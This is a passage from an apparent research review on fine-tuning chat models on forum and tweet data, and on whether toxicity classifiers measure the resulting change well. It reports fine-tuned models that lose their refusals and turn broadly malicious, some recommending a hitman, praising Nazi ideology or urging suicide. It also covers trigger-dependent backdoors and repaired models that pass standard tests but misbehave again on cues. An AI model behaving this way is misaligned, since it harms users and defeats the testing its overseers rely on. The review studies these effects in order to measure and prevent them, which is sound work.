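When GPT-4o-mini chose the tweets, the better ones raised the risk score by 22 points and the junk by 23, so nearly all of the damage came from training on tweets of any quality. Long, ignored tweets did much less damage than short, viral ones. When Xing and colleagues varied length and popularity separately, short tweets gave a score of 89.8 and long ones 61.2, while popular tweets gave 71.2 and ignored ones 64.8. Length seems to matter more than popularity for refusals, which is a bad sign for forums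 where most replies are a line or two.

The starting score of 61.4 is high for a chat model. The comparison model had also been trained on the 5,000 instruction examples, which may already have weakened its refusals.

### Malicious answers to ordinary questions

Emergent misalignment, the broad harm that can follow narrow fine-tuning, first appeared in models trained to write insecure code. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or explanation. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new requests.

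The researchers also asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, including some that recommended hiring a hitman or praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. After fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

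Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become malicious. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The second comparison is more informative because only the requests differed. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples matters, not just what it writes.

If they are right, the way a developer formats forum posts could change what the model learns. In a chat format, a member's insult becomes the assistant's answer to a user, with nothing to explain the hostility. An opening instruction that names the community, like the one in *RedditPersona*, would explain it, much as the teacher's request explains the insecure code. The model might then be hostile only when the instruction is present. That would be useful, but a developer who tested the model without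 naming the community could miss the harm. Betley and colleagues similarly trained models that misbehaved only when a particular trigger, such as one word, appeared in the prompt.

Formatting also affects where the harm shows up. In another experiment, a model was fine-tuned on about 15,000 number sequences that GPT-4o had written after being told to be evil, and which often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The fine-tuned model gave the most misaligned answers when the test questions had the same layout as the training data. The insecure-code models also gave more misaligned answers when they had to answer in a Python template, including models that had previously seemed unaffected.

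Emergent misalignment can occur in a model that has no safety training to undo. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, at a higher rate than in its chat version. The comparison is rough because the base model answered everything with code and the researchers had to embed their questions in a programming task.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice, like fine-tuning on bad code, can make a model broadly harmful. In experiments at OpenAI, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers had this effect for every subject, and fine-tuning on the correct ones did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked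 for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as susceptible as the normal one.

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, and mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were wrong. If forum posts worked the same way, a polite health forum with a lot of confident bad advice might be riskier training data than a rude forum with good advice.

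The OpenAI researchers examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, about 2.1 million in this case. They looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. The one that most strongly influenced misalignment was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Artificially increasing it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and reducing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

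Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in its original training, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the ones that would give it. Those characters also do other bad things, so the harm spreads. Hostile forum posts look worrying on this account because they resemble the toxic speech that activates the feature, but none of the experiments used such posts.

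### What ordinary human writing did

Language models wrote the training answers in these experiments, unlike forum posts, which are written by people. The OpenAI researchers therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o on ten sets of human writing, including code and answers to mathematics problems and general questions. Some sets contained faulty material, such as insecure code or wrong solutions.

Several of these models scored moderately or highly for misalignment, but they were also incoherent, and the two problems appeared together within 5 to 10 training steps. When the researchers excluded models that were too often incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Faulty data produced only slightly more misalignment than sound data, and not consistently. The toxic persona feature was not very active in any of these models.

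Some of the answers that counted as misaligned were closer to bad jokes than to malice. When asked about a neighbour who kept walking on the lawn, a model trained on harmless Python code suggested asking politely, then putting up a sign, and finally urinating on the lawn every morning "to assert dominance".

Betley and colleagues summarise these results as broad misalignment from incorrect human-written data, while noting its strong link with incoherence. But Wang and colleagues think it is probably a different effect. They suggest that human writing is unlike what a trained chat model would produce, and that training on such unfamiliar text destabilises the model. To test this, they had GPT-4o make small changes to the answers in four of the datasets. Many were hard to notice, but models trained on the edited answers were more coherent and less misaligned.

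This is the best evidence that ordinary human text doesn't automatically turn a chat model malicious. But wrong mathematics is very different from a board where a third of the posts are toxic, and Wang and colleagues say that more clearly malicious human data might still cause real emergent misalignment.

Harmless human text had a worse effect on a model without safety training. For internal tests, OpenAI keeps a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request. Before any further fine-tuning, 7% of its answers were misaligned, and about half of those recommended suicide to someone who had asked for help with an everyday problem. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data raised the misalignment rate as much as threefold, to about 21%, although its answers remained coherent.

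The misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, so fine-tuning had strengthened an existing flaw rather than created a new one. The researchers don't know whether other models would behave this way. If they do, a developer who starts from an "uncensored" model could get more harmful answers than they would expect from either the forum or the original model.

### Swearing without malice

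Forum posts often combine crude language with hostility. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment on the effect of crude language alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, wrote about topics taken from Wikipedia article titles. A second model rewrote the answers with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then screened out any rewrites that were hostile to the reader or disparaged a culture or ethnic group, which left about 2,000 examples for fine-tuning.

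The fine-tuned model answered the same kind of open questions as the insecure-code models. It was less coherent and behaved like a person who swears a lot. When a user said they were bored, it asked what was boring them, called them a crude name and offered to help. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage. These answers are unusual for a chat model but not malicious.

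The automated judge gave the bored user's answer zero out of 100 for alignment. An early test had already shown that the judge marked down harmless answers for swearing. Switching to a different judging model and telling it to ignore tone and profanity reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it.

The author then read the 75 answers that the judge had rated worst. The copy of the post on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, gives the number of clearly malicious ones as "1075", which is impossible. It probably means 10 out of 75, but that is a guess. Two more answers were selfish but not malicious. A comparison model gave no malicious answers, so swearing had some harmful effect, though a much smaller one than the judge's scores implied.

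The experiment was informal, with one small model and one main reader. It also removed the kind of hostility found on many forums, so it can't show how fine-tuning on real insults would affect a model. But its result is a strong reason to read a sample of a forum model's worst-rated answers before concluding that fine-tuning has made the model dangerous.

### Reasoning and reading after training on tweets

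Xing and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether tweets make models less capable. They trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures of short, viral tweets and long, ignored ones, then tested it on school-level science questions that required reasoning and on finding information in long texts. They also reported a risk score for harmful instructions.

| Share of viral tweets in the mixture | Science questions correct | Long-text score | Risk score |
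|---|---|---|---|
| No training on tweets | 77.2% | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% | 72.1% | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2% | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3% | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1% | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2% | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Science scores fell steadily as the share of viral tweets rose. The risk score jumped as that share went from 20% to 50% and then levelled off, so a model can lose most of its refusals well before most of its reasoning ability.

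In most of the wrong science answers, the models skipped reasoning steps. After training only on viral tweets, the model gave no reasoning in 84% of its wrong answers. This makes sense for a model that was just trained on tens of thousands of texts under 30 tokens long.

Training on junk tweets did much less harm to reasoning when the tweets were sorted by content. The science score was 67.7% when GPT-4o-mini had classed all the tweets as junk, but 77.6%, about the same as before training, when a fifth of them were better tweets. Fine-tuning on a forum with a modest share of thoughtful posts might therefore do little damage.

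The popularity of the training tweets affected reasoning more than their length did. Models trained on popular tweets scored 54.1% on the science questions, while those trained on ignored tweets scored 70.7%. The gap between short and long tweets was 10 points. Developers sometimes keep only a forum's most upvoted posts, hoping to get better data. That filter could make the model worse at reasoning if forum upvotes behave like engagement on Twitter, which would need testing.

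A personality questionnaire showed larger but less reliable changes. The psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on viral tweets alone. But it was 39.7 after training on long, ignored tweets and 29.4 after an even mixture, so it didn't rise steadily with the share of viral tweets. Xing and colleagues also caution that their findings apply to Twitter/X posts and these models, and that other platforms might have different effects.

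A fine-tuned model can seem malicious because it has become less competent. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested their behaviour and abilities. Ministral-3-14B showed the largest rise in harmful behaviour and also lost 6.7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment may be mistakes. A forum-tuned model that gives dangerous medical advice might likewise be confused rather than hostile, but the advice would still harm people who followed it.

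### A persona, or closeness to the training data

Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to features that represent misaligned characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that it is ordinary generalisation, in which a model behaves as it did in training when new prompts resemble the training prompts.

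One study took 822 prompts that people had written to chatbots and used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data. GPT-5.4 then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm. Over 12 combinations of models and datasets, the average correlation between distance and harm was -0.73, where -1 would mean that harm always falls as distance grows. For the same models without fine-tuning, the correlation was about -0.07.

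The result is strong, although some details of the analysis make it look stronger. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts by distance from the training data in sets of up to 20 and reported the average harm in each set, which smooths out a lot of variation. They also show the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, but it held across many layers. In three of the four datasets, prompts that left more freedom in how to answer were also closer to the training data, so that freedom may explain part of the pattern.

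Li and colleagues offer other evidence against a general evil persona. They reason that if fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil character, the fine-tuned model should resemble one instructed to be evil. The average correlation across four models was only -0.08 with such an instruction, compared with -0.75 after fine-tuning. But the results with the instruction varied widely between models. Olmo-3.1-32B had nearly the same correlation with the instruction (-0.66) as after fine-tuning (-0.65), while another model had a strong positive correlation with the instruction.

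Another experiment tested whether all misaligned models share one internal direction for misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Two datasets can apparently cause similar harm through different internal changes.

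The two accounts may be partly compatible. Wang and colleagues don't claim that the model becomes one character on every prompt, and a persona feature could become more active on prompts that resemble the training data. A prompt's distance from the training data predicts where the harm appears, but it doesn't explain why training on bad medical advice leads to malice rather than just more bad advice. The OpenAI experiments address this, since turning up a single feature was enough to make an unmodified GPT-4o misaligned. But those experiments used GPT-4o, while Li and colleagues used open models, so neither group has tested its explanation on the other's models.

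The accounts suggest different expectations for forums. If closeness to the training data matters most, a chat model fine-tuned on a hostile board should be at its worst in threads like the board's own and much less affected when someone asks about tax forms. The polite BlenderBot similarly behaved best in conversations like those it had learned politeness from. If a persona matters most, enough hostile posts could affect how the model answers the tax question too.

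Li and colleagues rewrote datasets so that the same content appeared either as advice or as computer code, and found that changing the format lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. By analogy, fine-tuning on plain threads may cause less hostility in a chatbot's answers to everyday questions than fine-tuning on the same posts in question-and-answer form. This is speculation until someone tests both.

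Comparisons of this kind need more than one overall score. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous content and abuse. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they calculated the shift as

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 50% to 70% counts as 0.4, because the behaviour covered 40% of the distance to the worst possible rate. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the original insecure-code work. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions on average, yet their shift in discrimination was 0.18.

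The overall rate still gave a reasonable idea of how much a model had changed, but it was a poor guide to what had changed, especially for deception.

Their method would need adjusting for a forum model. They exclude test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it. A model fine-tuned on a hostile board learns abuse and discrimination from the posts, so evidence of wider damage would have to come from behaviours the board doesn't teach, such as lying about facts or explaining how to make a weapon.

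### How much of this applies to Reddit or 4chan

None of these studies reports fine-tuning a chat model on Reddit or 4chan threads and then testing all four effects. The tweets used by Xing and colleagues are the closest to forum posts, but they lack the back-and-forth of a thread, and the researchers chose them for popularity or quality, not hostility. The studies that fine-tuned models on forum posts mostly measured style. For instance, Cima and colleagues found that a Llama-2 chat model wrote more toxic replies after training on political subreddits, but they did not check whether it still refused harmful requests. Work on 4chan text in pretraining concerns a stage before the model has any safety training to lose.

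A researcher could test this directly by fine-tuning copies of the same chat model on equal amounts of text from a hostile subreddit, a civil subreddit with posts of similar length, and general instructions. The general instructions would show how much any fine-tuning weakens refusals, and the civil subreddit would show the effect of short posts without the abuse. Only the additional weakening from the hostile subreddit could be attributed to its hostility.

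Fine-tuning on forum posts will very likely weaken a model's refusals, because fine-tuning on harmless data or ordinary tweets does too. It could plausibly impair reasoning somewhat if the posts are short. Broad malice seems less likely, because ordinary human writing rarely produced it in coherent models. However, a forum where people routinely give each other harmful advice would be a more severe test than any of the human datasets OpenAI used.

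### Repairing a fine-tuned model

Emergent misalignment from insecure code was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on correct answers for 35 steps of four examples each, which makes 140 examples, although they give the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. After training on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, and after training on correct health advice, 0.5% were.

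On a wider set of tests, all the harmful behaviours became rarer, though some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Correct answers on an unrelated subject seem to have stopped the harm from spreading without fully undoing what the model had learned about code. This is encouraging for forum models, because a few hundred sensible answers on other subjects might remove harmful advice elsewhere and leave the community's voice mostly intact, but both effects would need checking before anyone relied on this.

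The write-up of the profanity experiment suggests that such repairs may work less well on a model that has changed its manner without becoming malicious, but it reports no test of this. Harmless data can also weaken refusals, as the Dolly experiment suggests, so a repair that stops malicious answers could still leave the model more willing to help with harmful requests. The repair data should probably include some refusals, and the developer should test refusals again afterwards.

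The damage from tweets was harder to undo. Xing and colleagues trained models on viral tweets and then on instruction examples, which they increased from 5,000 to 50,000. The 50,000 examples contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the tweets, but even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points behind on the science questions, 9 points behind on long texts and 17.4 points worse on the risk score. Further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text helped less than the instructions.

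Criticism from a stronger model also helped with reasoning. After six rounds of GPT-4o-mini pointing out mistakes and the damaged model trying again, the damaged model skipped steps about as rarely as the original. It made more errors when it criticised itself than when it received no criticism. The stronger model's criticism corrects individual answers without changing the damaged model's weights, so it would be needed every time someone used the damaged model.

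Stopping fine-tuning early does not reliably prevent emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on insecure code began to learn the task before it gave malicious answers, but both its skill at the task and its rate of malicious answers then kept rising. There was no clear point at which it had fully learned the task but was not yet giving malicious answers.

Checking the model's internal features may give an earlier warning than reading its answers. In the OpenAI mixtures, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment tests still detected nothing. A developer with a similar tool could track that feature while adding forum posts in stages. Its activity might rise simply because the posts contain toxic speech, however, so a rise would justify more thorough testing but wouldn't prove broader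 harm.

Some remedies only hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work by others in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved again when the prompt contained a particular cue. For a forum model, the obvious cues are the community's name, its slang and the layout of its threads. A developer who repairs such a model should therefore test it with the same harmful requests and ordinary questions both in a plain chat and inside a typical thread.

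## Whether toxicity classifiers can measure the difference

Researchers who compare a model's toxic share with a forum's mostly rely on a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be seen as rude, hateful or abusive. These classifiers make many mistakes on forum posts. If they make mistakes at different rates on the model's posts and the members' posts, the amplification ratio can change even when the amount of abuse stays the same.

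### How a score becomes a rate

Training a classifier starts with people labelling examples. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a toxicity classifier built at Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective. Raters marked each of 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or not, with toxic defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. The researchers then trained a neural network to score the comments marked toxic high and the rest low.

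According to Gehman and colleagues, Perspective was trained on a private collection of comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Detoxify, which Wald and Pfahler used on their forum models, is openly available. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Detoxify was trained on data from three public competitions run by Jigsaw, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

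Perspective scores each text without the thread around it. It also scores only the first 501 characters, which could by itself distort a comparison between members' posts and a model's. If a member puts an insult at the end of a long post, the score won't reflect it. A model trained on examples cut off at 128 tokens will tend to write posts of 500 characters or less, which Perspective scores in full.

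Perspective's score runs from 0 to 1. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic, because Jigsaw adjusts the scores to match the frequencies in a set of labelled comments. But half of the comments in that set are toxic, as Hartmann and colleagues note, whereas toxic posts are rarer on most forums. A score of s multiplies the odds that a post is toxic by s/(1 − s), so a score of 0.9 multiplies them by nine. On a forum where 5% of posts are toxic, the odds rise from 5:95 to 45:95, a probability of 32%. The table gives the probability for other scores, assuming that Perspective works as well on the forum's posts as on Jigsaw's set.

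| Score | If half of all posts are toxic | If 37% are toxic | If 5% are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 58% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 84% | 32% |

To get a rate, a researcher chooses a threshold and counts the posts that score above it. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless posts but misses more abuse. On a mostly civil forum, nearly all the posts that score just above 0.5 are harmless. Papasavva and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 on /pol/, Nudo and colleagues 0.6 on X, and Kumar and colleagues 0.9 on the severe toxicity scale for Reddit, so their rates are not directly comparable.

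### Harmless posts with high scores

In the Wikipedia comments, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), compared with 11% of those containing "black". Early versions of the classifier therefore gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

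Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words. On artificial sentences about different groups, the classifier's score for separating toxic from harmless text rose from 0.952 to 0.960, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Its performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. But the researchers chose the words from a list of 51 identity terms, and such a list would not include a forum's own slang.

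Dialect causes larger errors. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on two sets of labelled tweets and measured how often they wrongly flagged harmless ones. The classifier trained on the first set marked 46.3% of harmless tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. That set came from a search for terms linked to hate speech, and 77% of its tweets were offensive, so the classifier had seen few harmless examples. The second set was more ordinary, but the classifier trained on it still marked 26.0% of harmless African American English tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones.

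Perspective had the same fault. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English, at 95%. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found the same problem in toxic-bert, a more recent open model from the team behind Detoxify. It scored African American English 1.8 times as high for toxicity as standard English and 8.8 times as high for identity hate.

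Part of the error comes from the people who label the examples. When Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, 42.5% of the answers were yes. Among other workers, who were told the tweets' dialect, the figure was 33.1%.

Toxicity ratings also vary with raters' beliefs. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. People who scored higher for racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive (correlation −0.51). In a second study of 571 posts, Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high for racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and Perspective's scores matched neither group's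 ratings closely.

In-group banter is probably the most relevant case for a subculture corpus. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often use slurs for each other affectionately, and the service could not detect this.

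Newer systems have not solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general chat models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post's use of the slur as reclaimed or derogatory. None of the systems reliably matched the community's labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The test was somewhat harsh on the moderation systems. One was built to check requests to chatbots, and the researchers treated any request it marked as harmful as if it had labelled the slur derogatory.

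### Scores that change over time

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring the prompts that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. The number that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues call this a 49% decrease, but by their counts it is 46%. They also rescored the output of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The share of output rated toxic changed for only 13 models, but this altered 24 positions in the ranking, and one model moved from 35th to 23rd.

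A developer could easily make this mistake with /pol/. The 37% toxic share comes from scores that Papasavva and colleagues collected by 2020. If the later version of Perspective lowered the board's rate by 46%, as it did for the prompts, the rate would now be about 20%. A model that copied the board perfectly would also have a rate of about 20%, and dividing that by the published 37% would give a ratio of 0.54, which would look like strong softening. The change on /pol/ could be larger or smaller, because the prompts were halves of sentences from web pages. Scoring the members' posts and the model's posts at the same time would avoid the error.

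Researchers will soon be unable to measure the difference with Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped accepting new requests to use Perspective in February 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still study old scores, but they will not be able to use Perspective to score new posts from a fine-tuned model. To compare new models with forums that Perspective scored, they will have to rescore the forums' posts with another classifier.

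### An apparent rise of 54%

Suppose that 5% of a forum's posts are toxic, and that a classifier catches 80% of the toxic posts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate is

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%

Now suppose that a fine-tuned model also writes toxic posts 5% of the time, but that its harmless posts use more in-group words, so the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. The measured rate is

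0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 10% = 13.5%

The measured ratio is 13.5/8.75, or 1.54, an apparent rise of 54% even though the model writes the same amount of abuse. Generating more posts wouldn't help, because a larger sample reduces chance error but doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes.

A fine-tuned model can double the classifier's false alarms just by using more of the forum's slang. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts without in-group words and 20% of those with them. It will then flag 5% of all harmless posts if a sixth of them contain such words, and 10% if 44% do. The measured rise would reflect a real exaggeration of the forum's slang, but not an increase in abuse.

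The error can also make a model look milder than the forum. If a chat model picked up hardly any of the slang, the classifier might flag only 2% of its harmless posts, and its measured rate would be lower than the forum's even if it wrote just as much abuse. The table compares these cases with the forum's measured rate of 8.75%.

| Model | True toxic share | Harmless posts flagged | Measured share | True ratio | Measured ratio |
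|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same abuse, same slang | 5% | 5% | 8.75% | 1 | 1 |
| Same abuse, more slang | 5% | 10% | 13.5% | 1 | 1.54 |
| Same abuse, hardly any slang | 5% | 2% | 5.9% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Twice the abuse, same slang | 10% | 5% | 12.5% | 2 | 1.43 |

The errors cancel in the first row, but the last row shows that equal error rates cancel completely only when the model and the forum have the same true rate of abuse. Otherwise they pull the ratio towards 1, because false alarms add nearly the same amount to both measured rates. The effect is strongest when abuse is rare. If a model doubled the abuse on a religious forum from 0.5% to 1% of posts, the measured share would rise only from 5.4% to 5.75%, a ratio of 1.07.

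Some evidence suggests that classifiers' errors differ between human and machine text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 human-written documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs by hand, and agreed with Perspective on 88% of the human texts and 80% of the machine texts. With samples this small, that gap could be due to chance. The correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores was also lower for the machine texts, at 0.65 compared with 0.83, which is harder to explain by chance. GPT-2 often wrote incoherent text, so a recent model's posts might be easier to score.

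### Coded hate can hide a real increase

Classifiers also miss abuse that takes background knowledge to recognise, such as a number, a joke or a pair of brackets that members of a subculture read as an attack on a group. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies showing that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate and detects antisemitism only at a very basic level. Perspective can also miss abuse in languages other than English. It scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

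Suppose that 4% of a forum's posts are openly abusive and another 4% are abusive in coded language. A model fine-tuned on the forum writes less open abuse (3%) but twice as much coded abuse (8%). The classifier catches 90% of the open abuse and 10% of the coded abuse, and flags 5% of harmless posts from both the forum and the model.

| Posts | Open abuse | Coded abuse | True total | Measured share |
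|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' | 4% | 4% | 8% | 8.6% |
| Model's | 3% | 8% | 11% | 7.95% |

The true ratio of the model's abuse to the forum's is 1.38, but the measured ratio is 0.92. A developer would conclude that the model was slightly milder than the forum, when it was writing over a third more abuse.

If a model's safety training discouraged slurs but not coded phrases, fine-tuning on the forum could plausibly teach it the coded phrases faster than the slurs. None of the studies that found polite models checked for this.

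### Other ways to measure

Human raters who belong to the community can tell when a slur is a greeting and when an ordinary phrase is an attack. But the link between racist beliefs and lenient ratings suggests that members of a hostile board may not regard its hostility as abusive. Outside raters notice the hostility but misread the banter. Even workers from one general pool disagree. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, pairs of workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance.

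It would be better to have both forum members and outsiders rate a mixture of members' and model posts without knowing which is which, and to report a ratio for each group of raters. If both ratios are well above 1, the case for amplification is strong. If only the outsiders' ratio is high, the model may be overusing the forum's slang. But rating thousands of posts is expensive, and reading abuse for hours can harm the raters.

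Counting words from a list of slurs and profanities is easy, and anyone can repeat the count years later with the same list. But the count doesn't distinguish insults from quotations, and it misses abuse that uses ordinary words. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from producing any word on such a list, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 48% to 43%. With no prompt, their figures imply that the chance of a toxic output fell by only about a fifth, so most of what Perspective counted as toxic didn't depend on the listed words. Members of the subculture can add their own coded terms to a list, but it will go out of date as the slang changes.

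A large language model can read a whole thread, judge each post against a developer's definition of abuse, and explain its decision. But in the profanity experiment, one such judge marked down harmless answers because they contained swearing, and better definitions may not help much. Chance and Chang gave their models explicit explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use, which changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions. Some of the moderation systems didn't respond to such instructions at all.

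Misspellings also affect these judges. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge whether each of 3,822 short texts supported one of two people or neither. They then added typos and informal spelling to the same texts and removed punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, these changes together altered 12.3% of the decisions of Llama-3.1-8B and 2.1% of those of GPT-5.4. A judge was far more likely to switch from "neither" to a person than the reverse, by a factor of up to 120. If a model writes tidier posts than the members do, such a judge could overestimate the bias in the members' posts and make the model look mild by comparison. But the study tested judgements about stereotypes, so the effect on toxicity ratings may differ.

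**Correction with hand-labelled posts.** If a classifier catches a share t of toxic posts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the true rate can be recovered from the measured rate m:

true rate = (m − f) / (t − f)

For the model with more slang, this gives (13.5% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 5%, which is correct. But the developer has to measure the error rates on the model's own posts. Using the forum's false alarm rate instead gives (13.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 11.3%. The ratio would then be 2.3, further from the true ratio than the uncorrected 1.54.

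A simpler method is to label random samples of the flagged and the unflagged posts. In the same example, the classifier flags 13.5% of the model's posts, and about 296 out of 1,000 flagged posts would be truly toxic. So would about 12 out of 1,000 unflagged ones. The estimate is

13.5% × 29.6% + 86.5% × 1.2% = 5%

with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.3% to 5.7%, if the classifier has scored enough posts to fix the flagged share precisely. Labelling 2,000 posts picked at random, without using the classifier, would give a wider interval of about 4% to 6%. The developer would have to do the same for the members' posts.

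Most of the uncertainty comes from the dozen or so toxic posts among the unflagged ones, which the raters have to recognise. If the raters don't know the forum's coded language, they will miss the same abuse as the classifier, and the correction will make the estimate look more reliable than it is. This method is still the best of the four when the raters include people who know the community, because it shows how the classifier errs on each side.

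### The findings most exposed to these errors

Wald and Pfahler's comparison of social groups is among the results most likely to be distorted by identity words. Their prompts named the groups, the replies often repeated the names, and Wald and Pfahler acknowledge that the word "gay" alone raises a Detoxify score. Their comparison between models is more reliable. Every model answered the same prompts, so identity words can't explain why the WallStreetBets model scored so much higher than the starting model. Some of that gap could still be banter, if members of that subreddit call each other offensive names without hostility.

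A similar problem affects *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), which used Detoxify to compare models before and after fine-tuning. The models received the same prompts in African American English and standard English. If a fine-tuned model answers in the dialect of the prompt, its toxicity score may rise because of the dialect rather than because it has become more hostile. The paper also used GPT-4o to rate the answers for social bias, but GPT-4o isn't an independent check if it has the same dialect bias as Detoxify.

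Nudo and colleagues found excess toxicity in Google's models by comparing Perspective's scores for people's replies and machine replies. The two kinds of reply also differ in several other ways, so the scores need to be checked against hand labels for both. The study's hashtag and emoji counts don't have this problem. Roller and colleagues' classifier and word list gave very different ratios for the same Reddit-trained chatbot, so at least one of them must be a poor measure of the difference.

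GPT-2's toxic output rose sixfold after Gehman and colleagues trained it on toxic web pages, a rise too large to come only from a moderate change in false alarms. However, they used Perspective both to choose the pages and to score the output, which Hartmann and colleagues describe as a circular evaluation. If Perspective wrongly marked pages in a dialect as toxic, the model would learn to write more of that dialect, and Perspective would then count its output as toxic too.

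Findings are more secure when a second, simpler measure supports them. The offensive-language scores in *When Detection Fails* were low enough that they could reflect small differences in style, but swearing, which the researchers could count directly, rose along with them. Swearing isn't necessarily abuse, though, so even this result is better evidence about the models' manner than about how hostile they had become.

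## Whether cleaning the corpus also removes the community's voice

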